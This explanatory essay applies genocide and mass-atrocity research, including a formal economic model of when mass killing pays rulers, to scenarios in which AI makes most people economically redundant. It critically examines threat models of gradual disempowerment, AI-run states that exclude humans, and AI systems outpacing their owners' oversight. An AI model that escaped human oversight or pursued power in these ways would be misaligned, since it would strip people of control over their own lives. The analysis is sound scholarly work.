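# AI and Mass Disempowerment: What Genocide Research Says About When People Become Expendable

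## What atrocity research studies, and the question AI raises

Atrocity research studies how governments and armed groups come to kill civilians on a large scale, which conditions make such killing more likely, and what has prevented it. It began as an offshoot of Holocaust studies and now includes history, law, sociology and political science. *Ideology and Mass Killing* (Leader Maynard, 2022) reports estimates of 80 million to 200 million deaths in mass killings since 1900. The range is wide partly because scholars disagree about which killings to count. Even the low figure is more than double the 34 million soldiers who died in battle in the twentieth century.

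People who write about the long-run effects of artificial intelligence have recently asked whether ordinary people would stay safe if rulers no longer needed them, and atrocity research bears on that question. Rulers have always needed many other people to grow food, pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Some AI researchers suspect that this need is a large part of what has kept ordinary people safe from those in power. They worry that the need could end in an AI transition, a period in which AI systems take over much of the work that people now do, including government, policing and war.

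### Genocide, and what forecasters count instead

Genocide is a legal term, which the 1948 Genocide Convention defines as any of five kinds of act committed "with intent to destroy, in whole or in part", a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such. The acts are killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing living conditions calculated to destroy the group physically, preventing births within it, and forcibly transferring its children to another group.

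That intent is hard to prove because perpetrators rarely announce their aims as openly as the Hutu extremists in Rwanda who called Tutsis vermin and proposed to eradicate them. The International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states, will infer intent from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference is reasonable. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) argued that this standard makes findings of genocide rare by design. In the Bosnian case, the court held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent and punish genocide, but not for committing it. On 19 November 2026, nearly 78 years after the Convention, the court ruled for the first time that a state had committed genocide. It found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya minority, whom its army attacked in 2017, as ABC News reported in *In a landmark judgment, top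 UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026).

The Convention also leaves out political groups, because the Soviet Union and its allies rejected a draft that included them. To cover these groups, the political scientist Barbara Harff uses the term politicide, the mass killing of people targeted for their political position or opposition. In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, Harff (2003) classes Iraq's Anfal campaign against the Kurds, which most people call a genocide, as a politicide, on the ground that the regime targeted rural supporters of two Kurdish parties while other Kurds served in its army and bureaucracy.

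Forecasters mostly avoid both terms. The Early Warning Project, a programme of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, ranks countries every year by their risk of an onset, the start of a new episode of mass killing. It explains the choice in *Why We Assess Risks of Mass Killing Rather Than Genocide*. A statistical model needs past cases to learn from, and there are too few genocides. Harff's list has 37 episodes between 1955 and 2001, even with politicides included. People also use the word "genocide" for political ends. In late 2013, while the UN Security Council was arguing over peacekeepers, France called the violence in the Central African Republic a genocide in the making, and one observer cited by the project thought the label was meant largely to raise support. Forecasting genocide also requires predicting the perpetrators' intent.

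Under the project's definition, a mass killing occurs when an armed group's deliberate actions kill at least 1,000 civilians within a year because of their group membership, with perpetrators and victims in the same country. The definition does not require proof of intent to destroy a group. Leader Maynard finds that scholars' thresholds range from 1,000 deaths a year to 50,000 over five years, and calls the exact line rather arbitrary.

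One advantage of a low threshold is that it includes atrocities that somebody stopped. In *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset*, Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues (2020) object that in the standard genocide data, which use Harff's definition, intent is inferred from violence that lasts over six months and kills a substantial portion of the group. The data therefore leave out attempts that peacekeepers cut short, possibly including East Timor in 1999. Their own dataset has a threshold of 25 deaths and contains 201 episodes between 1946 and 2017.

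| What the definition covers | Source | Possible victims | Minimum deaths | Aim required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide | 1948 Convention | National, ethnic, racial or religious groups | None | To destroy the group, in whole or in part |
| Genocide and politicide | Harff | Communal, political or politicised ethnic groups | None | To destroy the group, inferred from sustained policy |
| Targeted mass killing | Butcher and colleagues | Political, ethnic or religious groups | 25 in a year | To destroy the group, or to make its members fear for its survival |
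| Mass killing | Early Warning Project | Any group the perpetrators see as distinct, including a class, a profession or the people of a region | 1,000 in a year | None beyond deliberate action |

Mass atrocity is the loosest term. It covers large-scale, systematic violence against civilians of any of these kinds, as well as crimes against humanity, war crimes and ethnic cleansing. People who work on prevention often say "genocide" when they mean mass atrocity, as Verdeja (2019) observes in *Critical Genocide Studies and Mass Atrocity Prevention*.

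The choice of definition matters for the AI question because people who have lost their economic value are not a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. If a government killed them for being a burden, this would probably not be genocide in the legal sense, unless they happened to share an ethnicity or religion. It would be mass killing under the Early Warning Project's definition, which includes groups defined by class or profession.

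### Ideology or strategy

Raphael Lemkin, a Polish-Jewish lawyer, coined the word genocide in *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944). His chapter on it covers political, social, cultural and economic techniques for destroying a nation, as well as killing. The academic field began in the 1980s, when its founders rediscovered him, as Moses (2022) recounts in *Fit for Purpose?*. Helen Fein had already compared countries under Nazi occupation, and Leo Kuper soon compared genocides across the twentieth century. Harff compiled her list of episodes over decades and tested statistically which conditions preceded them. Benjamin Valentino's *Final Solutions* (2004) treated mass killing in general as a strategy that leaders choose. Scott Straus, reviewing the field in *Second-Generation Comparative Research on Genocide* (2007), urged colleagues to study genocide alongside other organised violence against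 civilians. His book *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015) examined African crises that could plausibly have ended in genocide but did not.

Scholars disagree mainly about the role of ideology. Early work treated hatred and discrimination as the main causes. *Discrimination, Genocide, and Politicide* describes how attention later moved to the threats a regime faces, after statistical studies found that discrimination did not predict government mass murder very well. Valentino argues in *Final Solutions* that leaders kill to achieve their most important goals and remove what they see as their worst dangers. The Wilson Quarterly's review of the book replied that those goals need explaining too, because Jews were a threat to Germany only in Hitler's fantasies.

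Leader Maynard tries to join the two accounts, and the Armenian genocide suggests he is right to. In 1915 Ottoman leaders had a strategic worry that Armenian nationalists would side with Russia. But most Armenians were not doing so, milder measures were available, and other European empires with similar fears about minorities did not annihilate them. Leaders respond to threats, but ideology strongly influences which groups they see as threatening.

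The AI argument falls on the strategic side of this debate, because it rests on the assumption that those in power weigh what people are worth to them. But strategic theories explain killing mainly as a response to threat, and people can be useless to a ruler without being a threat. A ruler who no longer needs a population has one less reason to keep it alive, but does not yet have a reason to kill it. Anyone who expects killing to follow therefore has to explain the motive.

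### Needed, redundant, expendable

Disempowerment is the lasting loss of people's ability to influence the decisions and resources on which their lives depend. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could cause this without any sudden seizure of control, by taking over the roles that give people influence. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments respond to citizens because they need them, and will respond far less once AI drives growth. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in two versions of the disempowerment scenario, including Kulveit and colleagues', and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

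People are economically redundant if their labour adds little or nothing to what those in power want produced. They are expendable if those in power would lose little or nothing by their death or exclusion. Infants, the very old and many people with severe disabilities are economically redundant today, but in most countries a government that let them die would lose a great deal, because they have families, votes, legal rights and the sympathy of strangers. Redundant people become expendable only if these protections are also weak or absent.

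The idea of redundancy is older than AI. Marx wrote that capitalism keeps producing a "relatively redundant working population", in a passage quoted by the sociology magazine Global Dialogue. "Relatively" means that these people are superfluous to what capital requires, not superfluous in every sense. Shammas (2019), in *Surplus Populations and the State*, goes further and holds that a surplus population exists only where the state fails to bring people into productive work. Advanced AI would strain that claim, since machines might do all productive work better and more cheaply than people, though a state could still choose to value people for something else.

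AI raises the question of whether people have been safe because those in power needed them. If that need was their main protection, an AI transition that ended it would leave them exposed even if nobody wished them harm. If they were protected mainly by law, conscience, rival centres of power, or the difficulty of finding enough willing killers, losing their economic value would matter much less, unless AI weakened those protections too.

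### Killing, neglect and survival without power

"Exposed" could mean several things, and writers on AI tend not to distinguish between them. Kulveit and colleagues describe an extreme they call absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or the economy might stop maintaining the supply chains that keep humans alive. In the same passage, Kulveit and colleagues compare people to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. That is a different future, because the cattle's basic needs are met.

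The token-tax paper has a similar problem. It cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that live off oil instead of their citizens' labour, and says most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This describes Saudi Arabia and Oman poorly, because their monarchies provide for most citizens fairly well but give them little say in government.

It helps to keep three outcomes apart.

**Deliberate killing** requires someone to decide on it and others to carry it out. The atrocity datasets record this kind of killing, so they are most useful for studying it.

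**Death by neglect** happens when people die because those who could keep them alive do not bother to. The Early Warning Project counts forced mass starvation and the destruction of medical supplies as deliberate killing. It generally requires that the perpetrators meant to coerce civilians and could reasonably have expected widespread death, and it excludes the unanticipated consequences of policy. Suppose a government cut off support to redundant people to save money, foreseeing that many would die but wanting nothing from them. This case seems to fit neither category, because the government expected the deaths but did not coerce anyone. Atrocity data are therefore a weak guide to neglect, and the history of famine is a better one.

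**Survival without power** means people stay alive, perhaps comfortably, but have no lasting influence over what happens to them. The law of genocide does not cover this, because on the dominant reading the perpetrator must intend a group's physical or biological destruction. Deen-Racsmány (2026) notes in *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal "Intent to Destroy"* that both sides in the Myanmar case accepted this reading.

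One outcome can lead to another, since people without power are less able to resist neglect or killing. However, Butcher and colleagues think that most perpetrators of targeted mass killing care more about a political result, with the victims expelled or "cowed into irrelevance", than about physically eliminating a group. If AI had already made a population politically irrelevant, that motive for killing it would be weaker.

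### What past cases can show

As of December 2026, little published work joins these two fields. Work on AI and atrocities mostly treats AI as a tool for perpetrators or for the people trying to detect them. The Stimson Center's *Technological Change and the UN Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes* considers how new technologies should change the UN's list of risk factors and how monitors could use them. The article *How AI can either exacerbate or prevent genocides*, on genocideprevention.eu, uses a well-known ten-stage model of genocide to examine the part AI could play. Neither is about what happens when a population stops being useful.

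Past cases can help with that by showing how mass killing happens. Kerry Whigham, writing in Public Seminar, credits genocide studies with establishing that it grows out of a long process with many points at which someone could interrupt it, and an AI transition might have such points too. Past cases also suggest conditions that may be necessary for genocide. Harff found that almost all genocides of the previous half-century took place during or just after internal wars, revolutions or the collapse of regimes. And one good counterexample can disprove an assumption. Stalin purged the Red Army a few years before the German invasion, when he would need it most, so being needed has not always kept people alive.

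Genocide research often goes wrong in its choice of cases. *Fallacies of the comparative genocide paradigm* observes that serious comparative work has mostly consisted of studying a few major episodes one after another. Straus explained in a 2016 interview with The Fletcher Forum that theories built by comparing genocides only with each other predict far more genocide than has occurred. Most wars and upheavals pass without mass killing. Similarly, cases in which unwanted populations were murdered prove little about the effect of redundancy unless they are compared with cases in which unwanted populations were not murdered.

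Harff's study is also limited to states in crisis. She compared 126 internal wars and regime collapses to see which led to genocide or politicide. We can learn a lot from this about such states, but almost nothing about the situation the AI argument concerns, in which a rich, orderly state gradually stops needing its citizens.

Comparisons of this kind cannot yield a probability. Every regime in the historical data relied on human soldiers, officials and workers, so researchers have no case from which to estimate what happens when that reliance disappears. They can check whether people fared worse under rulers who depended on them less. Applying the results to rulers who don't depend on their people at all is still extrapolation, and a percentage derived that way would not deserve much trust.

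## How AI could take away most people's bargaining power

People have bargaining power when they can withhold something that others need. Workers can strike, taxpayers can hide their income, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Since early 2025, several writers have argued that AI could give rulers a substitute for all of these people. Their arguments overlap a good deal, but the writers disagree about who would end up with the power, and not all of their scenarios end in mass death.

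### Societies that no longer depend on people

The most general argument comes from Kulveit and colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They ask why economies, states and cultures give people a fair amount of what they want. One reason is deliberate control, such as voting, strikes and boycotts. The other is dependence. An economy needs workers, a state needs taxpayers and officials, and a belief system that ruins everyone who holds it tends to die out. They suspect that dependence matters more, and that we underrate it because we have never seen a society without it.

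In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. So the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people, who can pay because they also work. If AI did the work, workers would by default stop being paid, and businesses would produce for whoever had the money instead.

Governments depend on people for revenue, force and law. If AI systems produced most economic output, a government could tax the profits and would lose less by neglecting its citizens' education and health. Governments today recruit their police and soldiers from the population, so a government that harms the population too much risks those forces overthrowing it or standing aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both checks, and might let a state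 stop protests before they began. Officials and judges now apply the law with some discretion. If AI systems drafted and interpreted it, the rules might become so complex that citizens could not use them without AI help.

Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate anyway. A state that kept people in these roles might fall behind its rivals, and AI administrators would be cheaper. They also would not build their own power bases, take bribes or object on grounds of conscience. This would appeal most to the rulers who most need to be restrained by conscientious officials.

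At first the results might look good, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, the state pursues its own survival and treats people as threats or inconveniences to manage. People can no longer understand its laws, and it excludes them from decisions because it sees human judgement as a source of error or a security risk.

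Even in this extreme case, people survive but have no power. The deaths are mainly in the economic half of the argument, where they result from neglect and can happen without anyone wanting them.

Handing decisions to AI is not enough to produce either outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. People who delegate decisions remain in charge as long as they can change the rules or take back the authority.

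### States that live on AI income

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) focus on money. They argue that states and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power. States build schools and courts, and companies pay good salaries, because productive people make them richer.

Some states already live on resource rents, which are income from oil, minerals and other natural resources beyond the cost of extracting them. Earning this income takes little local labour. Better schools do not raise oil revenue, so rulers have less reason to build them. Drago and Laine expect AI income to work the same way, and they call the resulting loss of any incentive to invest in people the "intelligence curse".

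The comparison is less secure than Drago and Laine make it sound. The economist Paul Krugman describes the resource curse, the idea that resource-rich countries tend to do worse in the long run, as "familiar though controversial". The Intelligence Curse uses the example of the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has over $24 trillion in untapped minerals and where an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But untapped minerals produce no income, and the World Bank, in a passage the paper quotes, blames conflict, instability and authoritarian rule. Drago and Laine also acknowledge that some oil states, including Norway and Oman, have shared their income widely.

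Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its army and bureaucracy, and it has a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. AI does not run out, and robots could eventually do the soldiers' and officials' work too. Some autocrats have built welfare states because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people for long, since a ruler can go back to repression, and better surveillance and cheap drones could make revolt hopeless.

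In one of their historical examples, bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons favoured a small elite of warriors in chariots. Iron allowed rulers to arm a large part of the population, mass infantry displaced the chariots, and economic inequality fell. If this pattern is general, power could plausibly concentrate when armies need fewer people.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes an unlikely but extreme outcome in which elites withdraw into isolated, automated households. They would have an incentive to undo public education and no incentive to support a basic income. Eventually they "might see no reason for the masses to exist", once machines could provide the same services as people with less energy.

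### Killing without helpers

Another argument concerns killing rather than revenue. Anyone who wanted to kill a great many people has needed many willing helpers, who did not want to be killed themselves. On this view, that dependence made cooperation a better strategy than elimination, and it makes large societies possible. If machines replaced the helpers, a small group could eliminate its rivals and survive without them. One proponent calls this outcome "populectomy". The argument relies on human incentives, so it does not require AI systems with aims of their own.

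This argument is entirely about deliberate killing, which brings it closer to atrocity research than the other two. It gives a reason why mass killing might become easier, but it is much less convincing about why anyone would kill on such a scale. A faction might want to eliminate armed rivals, but most people aren't armed rivals to anyone. And if several factions had such machines, each would still have to fear the others.

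### Populations as a cost to competing states

A 2026 forum post, *Doom argument without ASI or misalignment*, tries to supply the missing motive. Its argument has seven premises and does not require artificial superintelligence (ASI), misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend), or anyone who wants genocide.

| Premise | Assessment |
|---|---|
| A nation's global power comes from military strength and trade | Roughly right |
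| Both require labour and resources | Sound |
| Killing its own population costs a nation labour | Sound while people work |
| Most capital and supply chains serve human consumers | True now, but less so if AI-driven industry grows |
| AI will automate most human labour | Uncertain, and most of the other arguments need it too |
| Resources that sustain people can go to arms, industry and exports | Weak |
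| Nations compete, and one with a many-fold advantage can overrun the others | Weak between nuclear powers |

The author reasons from these premises that feeding a population has so far benefited national leaders but will no longer do so after automation. A state that killed its people and redirected their resources would become many times stronger. States that refrained would be overrun, so each would have to act before the others did.

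The argument depends largely on the gain being "many-fold". If consumer spending is 70% of an economy, redirecting all of it to military and industrial uses would slightly more than triple the resources for those uses. But the argument also assumes that AI has automated most labour, which would probably make the economy much larger. Suppose output grew tenfold while people consumed what they do today. Their share would fall to 7%, and killing all of them would add less than 8% to the resources available for everything else, which is too small an advantage to conquer a rival. The argument would be somewhat stronger if military power depended more on land or energy than on total output, since people might still take up a large share of those.

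Redirecting the resources is also harder than the post suggests. Hospitals and bakeries are hard to convert into weapons factories. Exporting the food would require foreign buyers, and there would be fewer and fewer of them if other states followed the same logic.

A commenter argued that drones may be better than guns in a battle, but a country with few drones and some nuclear weapons can still deter an invader by threatening to retaliate. The author replied that the first nations to reach this stage would all be nuclear powers already. That reply seems to make the problem worse for the argument, which relies on nuclear weapons to explain why no coalition would stop the first state to kill its population. The same weapons would protect a state that refused to kill its own.

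The other main objection was inertia. The same commenter thought it unlikely that states would kill their own populations to reclaim resources, but agreed that welfare would compete for funding with autonomous weapons and supercomputers. In reply, the author described people losing their land and starving as food and water went elsewhere, perhaps followed by active killing if they resisted. This is more believable than the original argument, but it is a different claim because most of the deaths would now come from neglect.

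### Five premises

Between them, these arguments rely on five premises.

1. Labour stops mattering to rulers, because machines produce whatever those in power want.
2. Control over the machines, and over the state, gathers in few hands.
3. Rulers no longer need human enforcers to police, fight or kill.
4. Someone has a motive to harm people or to neglect them.
5. Nothing stops them, whether law, elections, conscience, foreign powers or revolt.

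| Premise | *Gradual Disempowerment* | The Intelligence Curse | Killing without helpers | *Doom argument without ASI or misalignment* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour stops mattering | Needed | Needed | Helpful, but killing a rival could pay even if the rival's work had some value | Needed |
| Control in few hands | Not needed, since everyone could lose control to AI | Needed | Needed | Needed only within each state |
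| No need for enforcers | Needed for the extreme outcome | Needed to rule out revolt | Needed | Needed, though unstated |
| Motive | Competition for resources | No return on spending on people | Rivalry between groups of people | Rivalry between states |
| Nothing stops them | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |

The arguments differ most in the motive they require. Rulers can neglect people simply because they prefer to spend the money on something else, but they need a positive reason to take on the cost and risk of killing them. Evidence that rulers often let people they have no use for starve would therefore support *The Intelligence Curse* but add little support for the argument about helpers.

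The premises are not independent, so guessing a probability for each and multiplying them would be a mistake. For instance, a government that automated its police would need fewer enforcers, concentrate control, and become harder to stop.

### How far automation has gone

Drago and Laine describe the early part of the path. The best AI models could solve 4.4% of a set of real coding problems in 2023 and 49% by the start of 2025. The length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. By December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

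Drago and Laine expected companies to first hire fewer junior staff, then lay people off from the bottom of the hierarchy upwards. They thought that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow this down, and that robots would take longer to replace manual workers. The delay in replacing manual workers matters a great deal for governments, because much of what they need from people is physical work. Armies, police forces and the ministries that direct them still consist mostly of people.

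Tax revenue may be a better measure of bargaining power than any test of AI ability. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies. The Intelligence Curse compares this with the share of state revenue that comes from oil in Norway (about 30%) and Saudi Arabia (75%), and suggests that the curse is taking hold when other states' revenues start to resemble theirs. As of late 2026, no government gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies. Norway meets the test yet treats its citizens very well, so the test measures whether a state has the financial means to ignore its people, not whether it does so.

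The first premise is therefore partly true of some office work, where AI can do a growing share of the tasks. It is mostly false of rulers, because governments still need people to fund and defend them.

### Could people keep some leverage?

Economists' standard reason to expect that people will still find work is comparative advantage. Even if AI were better than people at everything, it would be profitable to use AI where its lead was largest and leave people the tasks where they were least behind.

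The principle is correct, but it does not guarantee a living wage. If an AI system could do a person's daily work for two dollars of computing, no employer would pay the person much more than that, regardless of the price of food. The economic writer Matthew Barnett, whom Drago and Laine quote, put the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at about one in three before 2045 and about two in three before 2125. Carvalho adds that people who expect to lose to machines may stop learning difficult skills, which would shrink whatever advantage they had left.

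The blogger jesswhittles, in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, worries that people could become too irrelevant to control the resources they need to survive. A commenter replied that nobody can list every possible human skill, and that AI may lead to occupations as hard to imagine now as computer programming was 500 years ago. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left the more general thinking to people. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but a person decides when arithmetic is useful. If AI also does the general thinking, it could probably take on the new occupations as soon as they appeared.

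A critic makes a better objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax more than half of that income and give the revenue to people. The critic also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let competition take away their power, especially if truthful AI advisers warned them. The critic thinks that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

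Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this. They cite the English landed aristocracy, who had most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. They also warn that the state gains leverage over people who live on its payments, and that AI systems may work too fast for their owners to oversee. Owning shares protects people only as long as institutions enforce their rights as owners.

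The critic may well be right about the elite, but this would not help most people, who own little capital. The critic acknowledges this and expects wealth and power to become highly concentrated. The objection undermines the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but it barely affects the argument in *The Intelligence Curse*.

Voters could act while they still have power. The same critic thinks that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI to help them. There are reasons to doubt this. In one of the economic simulations behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete, so voters would feel richer during the years when they needed to act. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how governments rush relief to industries that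 visibly collapse but miss the slow loss of people's economic role. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies that profit from automation to spend some of the profits on influencing politics.

But displaced workers can organise as well as vote. Peter Turchin, who studies why societies become unstable, compares them with horses, which could do nothing when engines replaced them. The number of horses in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960. Turchin thinks unemployed graduates are especially good at organising. Lawyers worry him most, since Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained in law.

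Turchin expects the usual result to be revolution or civil war, but many of the genocides on Harff's list began in such upheavals. A revolt might force rulers to share the wealth, but it would also turn people they no longer needed into a threat, giving the rulers a motive to kill them.

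## A formal model of when mass killing pays those in power

*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) presents an economic model that treats mass killing as a calculated decision about income and power. In the model, the threat of revolt gives rulers a reason to kill. The model predicts that mass killing is most likely in countries with large resource rents, low labour productivity, a population polarised into rival groups, and institutions that constrain how rulers share the rents.

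AI income could resemble oil income, as Drago and Laine argue, so the model is probably the closest thing atrocity research has to a theory of when people become expendable. It is also simple enough to check by hand.

### Two groups and one income

The model divides a country into two groups. Group j rules and group i does not. The country's income in each period is

S = βN + R

where N is the number of people, β is what each of them produces, and R is resource rents, which do not depend on how many people there are. If 100 people each produce 1 and oil brings in 30, income is 130. If 40 of them die, the country loses 40 of output but still has its 30 from oil.

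The rulers decide how to share the income and whether to eliminate the other group, i. Group i can accept its share or rebel. A war destroys an amount d, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the population, so a group of 40 people out of 100 would win 40% of the time. The last parameter is δ, the weight that people put on the future. If δ is 0.95, the present period counts for 5% of a decision and all later periods together for 95%.

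Rohner (2017) explains the trade-off informally in *Natural Resources and Conflict*. A government that removes part of the opposition gets a larger share of the country's rents in the long run, but a smaller population also produces less, which Rohner calls the "shrinking pie" effect. If a country has very few natural resources, the lost output usually outweighs the larger share, even for a completely cynical government, but in an oil state it may not.

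In an earlier version of the paper, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010) say that their mathematics does not distinguish between killing people and driving them out, since both shrink the opposing group. So when the model implies that those in power gain from "killing", it implies only that they gain from getting rid of people, and a ruler who can push people across a border might choose expulsion instead.

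### When peace breaks down

Suppose nothing limits what the rulers may take or whom they may kill. In the February 2014 draft of the paper, peace then holds as long as R is below

R* = (d − βN)(1 − δ) + δβN_j

where N_j is the size of the ruling group. The last term, δβN_j, is what the ruling group's own members will produce in future. It is large if people are productive, in which case eliminating anyone is wasteful, and if the ruling group is large, in which case it is hard to defeat. The other term concerns the present. War damage, d, deters both sides from fighting, while current output, βN, is something a winner could seize at once. Patient people give all of this little weight.

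The formula makes more sense rearranged. The same condition holds when

(N_i ÷ N) × [(1 − δ)(S − d) + δ(R + βN_i)] < δβN_i

The left side is what group i can expect from a rebellion: its chance of winning multiplied by the prize. The prize is whatever income the war leaves this period, followed by all the rents and the group's own output once it has eliminated the rulers. The right side is what group i's members will produce in future. Rulers cannot credibly promise them more than that, because rulers gain by killing anyone who costs them more than they produce. If group i expects more from rebellion than its own future output, rulers cannot credibly promise enough to prevent it, and peace breaks down.

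Take a country of 100 people in which 60 belong to the ruling group, war destroys 50, δ is 0.95, and rents are 30.

| Output per person (β) | Peace holds while rents are below | Expected value of rebelling | Future output of group i | Outcome with rents of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5 | 28.2 | 38 | Peace |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 12.7 | 3.8 | No peace |

Both rows have the same rents and the same groups with the same strength, and the only change is that people produce a tenth as much. This makes rebellion less attractive, because there is less to win, but the value of keeping people alive falls much further.

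In the low-productivity row, war destroys more than the country's whole income of 40 for the period. This is odd but hardly affects the result. If war destroyed only 20, the threshold would be 6.2 instead of 7.7.

In the model, patient rulers have more reason to massacre people, because the damage from a war comes immediately while the benefit of having no rivals lasts. In the low-productivity country, reducing δ, which measures patience, from 0.95 to 0.5 would raise the threshold from 7.7 to 23, making peace easier to keep.

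The size of the ruling group also matters. If the group of 40 ruled instead, the threshold at normal productivity would fall from 54.5 to 35.5, because the other 60 would be more likely to win a rebellion and would demand more. This fits Harff's finding that genocide is more likely when the elite comes from an ethnic minority. But in their 2010 version, which has a different set-up, Esteban and colleagues found that larger groups had the greater incentive to kill. The prediction about group size is not reliable, because it changes with the details of the model. The effects of rents and productivity appear in both versions.

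### Limits on power, and why sharing can backfire

Most rulers cannot do whatever they like. In the 2014 draft, if some institution or outside power limits how badly they can treat group i, and R is below d, rulers exploit the other group instead of killing it.

The comparison between rents and war damage matters because a group with a 40% chance of victory can expect, on average, 40% of whatever the war leaves. This is less than the group's own output if the war would destroy more than the rents are worth. Rulers can then prevent a rebellion while paying the group less than it produces, so they profit from keeping its members alive. If the rents exceed the damage, rulers would have to pay the group more than it produces, which again gives them a reason to kill. In the low-productivity country, rents of 30 are well below war damage of 50, so limits on power would lead rulers to exploit the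 group instead of killing its members.

A stricter rule about sharing can make killing more likely. Consider a simplified calculation that leaves out war, in which the law entitles everyone to an equal share of income. With productivity of 1 and rents of 30, income is 130 and each person receives 1.3 but produces only 1, so each member of group i costs the rulers 0.3. The rulers keep 78 if they obey the rule and everyone lives, but would have 90 if group i were gone. If the rule entitled members of group i to only half of an equal share, the rulers would keep 104, more than the 90 they would have after killing them. In the low-productivity country, the rulers would gain by killing even under the half-share rule, since they would keep 32 by obeying it and 36 by killing.

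Esteban and colleagues illustrate this with a bad regime that outsiders force to treat a minority better. The regime may switch from discriminating against the minority to eliminating it, because what it owes the minority now depends on the minority's size. Their example is Darfur, in western Sudan, where government-backed militias began killing and expelling civilians in 2003. Estimates of the dead range from 70,000 to 400,000, and about 1.8 million of the region's 6.5 million people fled. Sudan was becoming a significant oil producer while its productivity remained very low. Peace agreements elsewhere in the country had also raised the prospect of elections, in which the size of each group would matter.

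Darfur fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because Esteban and colleagues chose the case as an illustration. They also cite the sociologist Michael Mann, who argued from historical cases that newly democratising regimes are more likely to commit murderous ethnic cleansing than stable authoritarian ones. Statistical studies have mostly measured how democratic a country is, not whether it is becoming more democratic, so they provide little evidence for or against his claim.

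The result also depends on somebody being strong enough to make rulers share their income but too weak to stop them from killing the people they must share it with. Foreign donors are often in that position, but a working court system usually isn't, because judges who can enforce a pension can also punish a murder. In a later chapter, *Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings*, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2016) draw the fairly modest conclusion that nobody can judge a minimum standard for minorities, or a threat to intervene if killing passes some level, without considering the country's economy and social divisions.

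Between 1960 and 2000, 50 of 152 civil wars involved mass killings, but none of 23 wars between states did, according to the data that Esteban and colleagues use. They explain the difference with the same logic, arguing that people inside a country have a claim on its income and foreigners do not. A government that kills foreign civilians does not reduce the number of people it will have to share its budget with.

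### Oil and mass killing, 1960 to 2007

The 2014 draft tests the model on data from 1960 to 2007. The data on mass killings come from Harff's list of genocides and politicides, so they cover mostly large, sustained episodes. A mass killing was under way in 3.5% of country-years (one country in one year), and 28 countries had at least one.

The estimated annual risk of mass killing was 3.3% for a country with no oil and 5.9% for an otherwise similar country whose oil production was worth 75% of its GDP. The risk nearly doubles only at a level of oil dependence that few countries reach. Even there, about 94 years in 100 would pass without mass killing. Most of what protects people in oil states therefore seems to remain when the economy hardly needs them.

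Autocracy was mostly not statistically significant once the regressions included control variables, which is surprising because several other studies find that democracies kill less. This result does not show that democracy makes no difference. Richer countries also tend to be more democratic, and Hoeffler (2016), in *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities*, reports that researchers have had trouble separating the effects of income and democracy. In one study democracy was no longer significant when the regression included income, while in another it was the more robust of the two.

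The oil result should be treated with caution because it rests on only 28 countries, so a few unusual cases could shift the estimate a good deal. The regressions also lack country fixed effects, which would compare each country with itself at other times. Without them, the apparent effect of oil may come from some other lasting feature of the countries that have it. Research on civil war makes this a real concern. Rohner describes one study that used fixed effects and found no robust effect of oil reserves on civil conflict, and another that still found a higher risk of civil war after oil discoveries.

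The results are also weaker for the onset of killing than for all years in which killing was under way. Oil money might prolong massacres more than it starts them, for instance by paying for an army that would otherwise have to stop. Causation could also partly run the other way, since atrocities depress the rest of the economy and so may raise oil's share of GDP.

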